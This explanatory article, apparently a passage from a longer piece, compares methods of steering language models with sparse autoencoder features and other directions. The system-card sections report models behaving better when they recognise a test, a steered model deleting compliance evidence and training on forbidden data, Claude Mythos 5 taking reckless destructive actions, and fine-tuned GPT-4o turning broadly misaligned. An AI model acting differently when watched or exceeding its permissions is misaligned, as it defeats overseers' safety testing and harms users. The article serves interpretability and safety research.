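Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor scores to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which they said often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Their results on detecting concepts support this, because the dictionary often contained a good detector but the matching label was on a different feature. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature with the matching label scored 0.695 at recognizing text that contained the concept. When the researchers used the training examples to choose the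 best detector from the whole dictionary, the score rose to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of a contrastive vector.

But choosing a better detector did not improve steering, as the table shows. The label is therefore only part of the problem, because a feature can respond to the right text and still do little to make the model write it.

The clamp did worst of all the SAE variants, which seems to be direct evidence against Anthropic's method. The gap narrowed with model size and layer depth. At the later layer of the larger model, the clamp scored 0.120 and addition scored 0.140, and the clamp won 49% of the comparisons. Oddly, Wu and colleagues also found that clamping to a very low value affected the replies much as clamping to a very high value did.

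The formula printed in AxBench may explain this oddity. Anthropic's clamp subtracts the feature's activation, which is never below zero. The printed formula instead subtracts the raw product of the encoder weights and the model's activations, without the bias and threshold. If that product is −5 on an unrelated token where the feature is inactive, Anthropic's clamp to 2 adds 2, but the printed formula adds 7, so a low setting could still produce a large edit. The formula may only be shorthand for code that includes the threshold, and if so, the oddity needs another explanation. Either way, the result is weak grounds for preferring addition to clamping in general.

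### Choosing features by what they do

Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most of the trouble came from how people chose features. They separated features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly change the output, and looked for a way to tell the two apart with little compute.

They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction would favour if it went straight to the model's final step. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turned the feature up strongly and checked whether it really made those tokens more likely. For the listed token that ranked highest, with rank *r* and probability *p*, they calculated

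$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the value of *P* with steering minus its value without. If steering raises a feature's best token to the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8, and it was negligible before, the score is about 0.8. In practice one run of the model per feature is enough.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing text that ended in "primary". The month feature produced years in the same way. A feature in layer 22 for "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

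Few features scored well at both detecting their tokens and producing them, and those that did often gave disappointing results when used for steering. For example, one feature whose top tokens begin with "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only the features whose output score was at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
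|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, which is correct when measured from the first row. But the rerun without selection had already raised the scores, possibly because it used different test instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain came from the rerun and a quarter from selecting features. At layer 20, selection accounted for most of the gain.

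The selected average also covers only the features that passed. If a concept's feature fails the test, this method can't steer toward that concept, whereas the figures for ReFT-r1 and prompting include every concept. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the same concepts or count the missing ones as failures. The selection clearly finds features that steer better than the rest, but it is less clear that it makes a dictionary competitive for someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept, and the prompt still scored about twice as high.

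These findings make the bridge feature look unusual. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of Gemma tended to have low scores for both detection and output, yet Anthropic got its most famous result from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The models and dictionaries differ, and the output score measures only the effect on the next token. A feature for an abstract subject might influence a whole reply without immediately making a particular word more likely. Anthropic had also picked the bridge feature out of millions and showed it because it worked, so the feature had in effect been selected by its output.

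Researchers often rank features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that such rankings missed better features across several tasks and steering methods. Features whose directions were close to that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize the behaviour, steered about equally well. The paper attributes this partly to feature splitting, which Anthropic had seen with base64, and suggests adding the related features back. Splitting would help explain why steering with a single well-labelled feature often works poorly.

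### An open version of Golden Gate Claude

Golden Gate Claude was one carefully chosen case, so the Eiffel Tower Llama is closer to a direct test of the demo than AxBench, which averages over hundreds of concepts. Its maker searched Neuronpedia for features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responded to the Eiffel Tower. Layer 15 of the model's 32 had only one clear candidate, feature 21576, with a maximum observed activation of 4.77.

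Casual attempts on Neuronpedia showed that the useful range of steering strengths was narrow. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at strength 11. But when asked for business ideas, it did not clearly mention the tower until strength 11.

To find the best setting, the maker tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and scored the replies as in AxBench, with an open OpenAI model as the judge. Three cheaper measures served as a check:

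- how improbable the unsteered model would have found the reply
- how often the reply repeated sequences of three words
- whether it contained "Eiffel"

The best steering strength was roughly twice the feature's maximum activation, or about half the typical length of the model's activation vectors at that layer. Above that, the model soon began to repeat itself, and at the highest strengths it wrote almost nothing but the letter E.

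Anthropic had clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum and the model still wrote in sentences, which puzzled the maker. The length of the vectors in the residual stream may explain this. At layer 15 of the Llama model, they have a length of about 15, so clamping to 10 times the maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the existing one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the vector added at the same multiple may have been much smaller relative to the stream. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to check.

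The final test used 400 new prompts and compared the steered model with an ordinary one whose system prompt told it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every reply. When steered by simple addition at the best strength, the model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, each out of 2. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency and also did better on the other two measures. Its overall score was 1.67, against 0.44 for the steered model. The steered model's overall score is lower than any of its three averages because a reply that fails completely on one measure scores zero overall.

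The maker then tried to improve the model. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more without making its replies less fluent or less relevant, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had found. The maker suggested that addition may overshoot once the model has written about the tower and the feature is already active. But overshooting should mainly harm fluency, which did not change. The maker also suggested that some parts of the model suppress the feature and the clamp overrides them. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the result comes from one feature in one model.

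Making the model's choice of words less random and penalizing repetition improved the replies further. Of 19 Eiffel Tower features across the available layers, the maker steered eight from the middle layers at once, using an automatic search to set their strengths. Adding more features raised the overall score only slightly, and the model mentioned the tower a little less. The eight features may have been near-duplicates, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy. This result seems to conflict with the advice to add related features back, though the two experiments chose their features differently.

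A short system prompt still beat the final version, so steering with a feature is a needlessly difficult way to make a chatbot talk about a landmark. Golden Gate Claude was memorable partly because the clamp worked badly by the standards of these tests. A model that mentioned the bridge smoothly whenever asked would have been less strange and scored higher.

### Finding directions without naming them first

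Every method in AxBench began with a named concept. This suits prompts and trained directions, because training data for a named concept is cheap, at less than a cent per concept by Wu and colleagues' estimate. A dictionary costs far more to train, and is worth the expense mainly if it finds concepts that nobody has named yet.

AxBench could not measure how useful SAEs are for finding concepts, although it depended on them for this to some extent. Its 500 concepts came from labelled SAE features, so the winning methods steered towards concepts that had already been identified with an SAE. Wu and colleagues noted that the two approaches can complement each other. One could use an SAE to find a concept, then train a better direction for it or simply write a prompt.

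The best example of a useful feature in Anthropic's October 2024 study is one for presenting multiple perspectives. Turning it up to 5 lowered the overall score on a test of social bias by about 3%. Bias fell in all nine of the test's categories, including by 17% for age and 7% for disability, and the model answered the questions about as accurately as before. A related feature for neutrality also reduced bias but made the answers slightly less accurate. The researchers had not expected features to have such broad effects. They did not compare these results with the fairly obvious alternative of a prompt asking the model to consider several points of view.

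Templeton and colleagues' internal conflict feature is a less obvious find. The professor and nurse classifier provides stronger evidence because Marks and colleagues measured the benefit. In that experiment, the dictionary helped mainly by showing which features the classifier was using.

Labelling failures also affect discovery, because people who browse a dictionary rely on its labels. In AxBench, the labelled feature was often a poor detector of the concept it was named after. Anthropic's immigration feature and the month feature show that even an accurate label may not predict what the model will write. Anyone who finds a promising feature this way still has to steer with it and compare the output with what a prompt produces.

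To test the second claim directly, researchers could hide an unfamiliar behaviour in a model and compare how often investigators find it with and without a dictionary. The steering benchmarks don't test this because they specify the target for every method in advance.

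## Feature steering inside Anthropic and OpenAI after the demo, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic ran something close to this test in 2025, when Samuel Marks and his colleagues held a red-teaming challenge in which teams had to work out what was wrong with a language model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify a behaviour they had not known about and trace it to the training data. That is encouraging for the second claim, although the teams only had to read features, not steer with them.

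Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have since used steering mainly to check whether something they found inside a model affects its behavior. Some of their steering vectors came from SAEs and others from contrasting prompts. The researchers usually added or subtracted a vector instead of holding a feature at a fixed value.

### Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognises a test?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on the model's abilities and safety tests published at its release, describes an unusually practical use of steering. During training, the model had become more likely to say that it was being tested, and models that say this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Good results might therefore show only that the model had recognised the test. Anthropic could discard the transcripts in which the model said it was being tested, but not those in which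 it noticed without saying so.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They then compared each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features whose activation increased most included several for fake or fictional content. The activation of one, labelled "fake or suspicious content", increased more than that of any other feature on two of the four sets of scenarios. In one of those sets, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

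To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, they steered against it with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE decoder directions, including the one for fake content. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." At every token, the researchers subtracted a multiple *a* of the chosen vector **d**:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a\,\mathbf{d}$$

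Clamping a feature to zero removes only as much as is there, while subtracting a multiple of its direction can remove more. In the earlier example, feature 1 is inactive in (3, 4, 1), so clamping it to zero changes nothing, but subtracting 4 times its direction gives (−1, 4, 1). The edit therefore removes a signal that the scenario is fake and also pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real.

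| Test | Unsteered model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not stated |

On the synthetic temptations, all 14 vectors made the model talk less about being tested, but only some increased misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misconduct was not just an effect of disturbing the model strongly. The control is less informative about the four contrastive vectors, because the researchers did not scale those to the same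 length.

In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that had been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance check. The ordinary model refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the researchers used a contrastive vector to steer the model away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests that the ordinary model had silently recognised the test, and that this contributed to its refusal. But the steered model also didn't discuss the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might just have made it reason less well.

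The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, with another model playing the user. The SAE feature for fake content and the contrastive vector for fictional scenarios stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour, so neither method of finding vectors had a clear advantage. With the fake content feature turned down, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" even though it wrote that this broke the rules.

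Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part, but not all, of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Steering with even the most damaging vectors did not make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4. This result is more useful than the Golden Gate Claude demo because it changes how far one should trust an ordinary safety test. But the researchers adjusted the steering strengths by hand and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsensical, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison with random features.

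### SAE features in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It also listed attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

Anthropic again steered against the model's awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the card, quotes the card's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. The model might therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real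 users. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. The quoted passages do not identify the vectors as SAE features or contrastive vectors, so they are evidence that Anthropic was still steering, but not that it was using an SAE to do so.

Anthropic trained another SAE for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, it read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features had affected the model's actions, much as Marks and colleagues had done with their classifier. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also studied the effects of suppressing the model's internal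 representations of being tested.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's summary of the system card gives this result without the method. The result fits the general pattern in the 2026 cards, in which Anthropic mostly uses model internals to learn what a model is representing when it misbehaves, and uses steering as a follow-up test.

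### Persona vectors

Jack Lindsey, who made the steering interface for Claude 3 Sonnet, was also a co-author of *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The paper computes each vector without an SAE, by contrasting examples of the model showing the trait with examples of it not showing the trait. The arithmetic is essentially the same as in contrastive activation addition.

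*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process is convenient mainly because it is automatic and needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Someone still has to name the trait, but no longer has to write the examples. Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it.

Persona vectors are also useful without steering, because a model's activations along the vector show how strongly it is expressing the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team used these activations to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent them.

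Andy Arditi, one of Chen's co-authors, had already done steering research outside Anthropic. He was the first author of a 2024 paper on refusal, which found that removing activations along a single direction could change whether a model refused requests. His co-authors on that paper included Nina Panickssery, the first author of the contrastive activation addition paper, and Neel Nanda, who had worked on Google DeepMind's anger feature. Arditi brought experience of contrastive steering to the persona vectors project, which used that method, while Lindsey brought experience of clamping SAE features.

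### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Lu and colleagues, again including Lindsey, extended persona vectors from single traits to whole characters. They worked mostly through research programmes, including Anthropic's fellowship, and used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know what distinguishes a chatbot's usual persona, which they call the Assistant, from the other characters it can play.

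The researchers wrote prompts for 275 roles, including a jester, a consultant and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 replies. A second model judged whether the replies played the part. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the successful replies to get one vector per role, then subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The result is the Assistant Axis, a contrastive vector made from an unusually wide range of contrasts.

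Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully adopt a role. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered Qwen model gave its real name, but when steered it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. At extreme steering strengths, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

The models also drifted along the axis without steering. They stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when simulated users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

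To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activations along the axis, which they call activation capping. If **v** is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, the capped vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \min(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

When $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is already at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. When it is lower, the formula adds just enough of **v** to bring it up to τ. A feature clamp, by contrast, always moves the feature to its chosen value *c*:

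$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Using feature 1 from the small example, with a minimum of 4 for the cap and a value of 4 for the clamp, the two edits give:

| Original vector | Cap along (1, 0, 0) | Clamp feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | (4, 4, 1) | (7, 4, 1) |
| (5, 4, 1) | (5, 4, 1) | (7, 4, 1) |

The cap leaves the second vector unchanged, while the clamp changes both. The cap measures a vector's full component along the direction, which is 5 in the second vector, so it doesn't need an SAE. The clamp uses the SAE's encoder, which attributes only 2 of that 5 to feature 1. Lu and colleagues describe their method as "clamping" activations along the axis, but it differs from the feature clamping used for Golden Gate Claude.

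The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get useful effects, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of their role-playing data, which was close to the average for the ordinary Assistant. Some ordinary replies must fall below that average, so the cap probably makes small changes in normal conversations too.

The team tested capping on prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a harmful character to play. Without capping, these prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% and left scores for mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence about the same. If the reduction applies evenly across that range, roughly 26% to 35% of the prompts would still have worked. The team chose the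 settings using the same kinds of tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Chanin and colleagues, who announced the capped Llama demo on Neuronpedia, noted that it was "not unbreakable".

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English minimum, the cap will change the model's replies even when the model hasn't drifted.

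Lu and colleagues present capping as adapted from earlier steering work by Turner, Panickssery, Arditi and their colleagues, and mention SAEs as another way to find directions. Capping thus draws more clearly on outside work than the 2024 clamp does, even though one of the paper's authors had built the clamp's interface. They had not put capping into a product, and described doing so as an open challenge.

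### Steering towards words a model might say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, another co-author of the refusal paper, and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a model keeps a small set of concepts in a form it can report and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside that set. They still use the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept a model represents, but the steering vectors they introduce come neither from an SAE nor from contrasting prompts.

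Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a model's effect on its own later output. The researchers make a small change to the residual stream at one layer and calculate how it would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

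Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "Soccer", for example, is the direction that on average most increases the model's tendency to output "Soccer", either immediately or later in the text.

An SAE feature may respond to a subject without making the model talk about it, as the feature for calendar months did. A Jacobian lens vector avoids this problem because it is defined by its effect on the output. Chalnev and colleagues had similarly chosen directions by measuring their effects on the output. However, the basic Jacobian lens method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it would need an extension to handle "Golden Gate Bridge".

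The simplest edit adds a multiple of the vector, as in ordinary steering. The researchers also swap two concepts. They measure how much of each vector is present, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. If the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a swap would turn (5, 2, 1) into (2, 5, 1).

Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped the vectors for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". Across many categories, a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. In one control, the researchers do clamp the strengths of certain concepts to their values from an unedited run. Those values vary from token to token, so this is closer to the patching in the Pythia paper than to keeping the bridge feature permanently active.

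Gurnee and colleagues also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" among the model's unspoken concepts during safety tests. Removing these concepts sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. Anthropic had already used SAE features and contrastive vectors in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card to study whether suppressing such concepts changes the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues used a third kind of vector.

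### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Other researchers had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance had the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

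OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. They ran it on the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. They then steered with the top 1,000 to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

OpenAI's researchers steered by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every token, like the default method on Neuronpedia, rather than clamping the feature. They increased the strength for each feature as far as they could while keeping incoherent replies to at most 10%. The feature with the greatest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting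 it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire made it give false answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many characters, and that training on bad advice strengthened the ones who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways.

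The feature might also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the health or code examples in the training data were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. This was a fairly easy test for the SAE, however, because the researchers already knew what bad behaviour they were looking for.

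It isn't clear that Wang and colleagues needed an SAE for the steering itself. They describe a parallel study by Soligo and others, who found a similar direction by subtracting average activations on aligned replies from those on misaligned ones. Adding that direction also made a model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models behave better. The SAE gave Wang and colleagues a set of separate features to investigate, and they said they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods, though this was their own judgement and not the result of a controlled comparison.

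OpenAI's researchers cite Turner et al. and Bricken et al. for adding decoder directions. For SAEs, they cite the Pythia paper, Bricken et al., and earlier work from OpenAI. They cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation as previous examples of steering with SAE features, and thank Trenton Bricken and Lindsey for feedback. OpenAI built its own dictionary, but it got the idea of steering with one at least partly from published research.

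Researchers without access to GPT-4o have since found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with single SAE features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

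### Where clamping is still in use

| Work | Source of the direction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card | SAE features and contrasting prompts | Subtract at every token |
| *Persona Vectors* | Contrasting examples of a trait | Add or subtract |
| Lu and colleagues | Ordinary replies compared with role-playing | Raise to a minimum |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Average effect on later words | Add, remove or swap |
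| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | SAE features | Add or subtract at every token |

None of these projects used the clamp from Golden Gate Claude as its main method. Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation is the latest published experiment covered here that held SAE features at fixed values. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card shows that the company still steered with SAE features in 2025, and it was still training SAEs in 2026. But its newer steering methods use other kinds of directions, even in projects involving people who had worked on the clamp.

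One likely reason is that researchers are asking different questions. Clamping works well for showing what a feature does because it keeps the feature on in every context. Researchers have less reason to fix a feature at one value when they want to stop a model from drifting, or to see whether it behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test. They can limit or subtract a direction instead, and for many traits, getting that direction from prompts takes less work than getting it from an SAE.

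In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found SAE features useful for explaining misalignment and steered models with them in experiments. The study doesn't show that they clamped the features, or that OpenAI steers any model it offers to the public. The repair they tested was further training, and 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.
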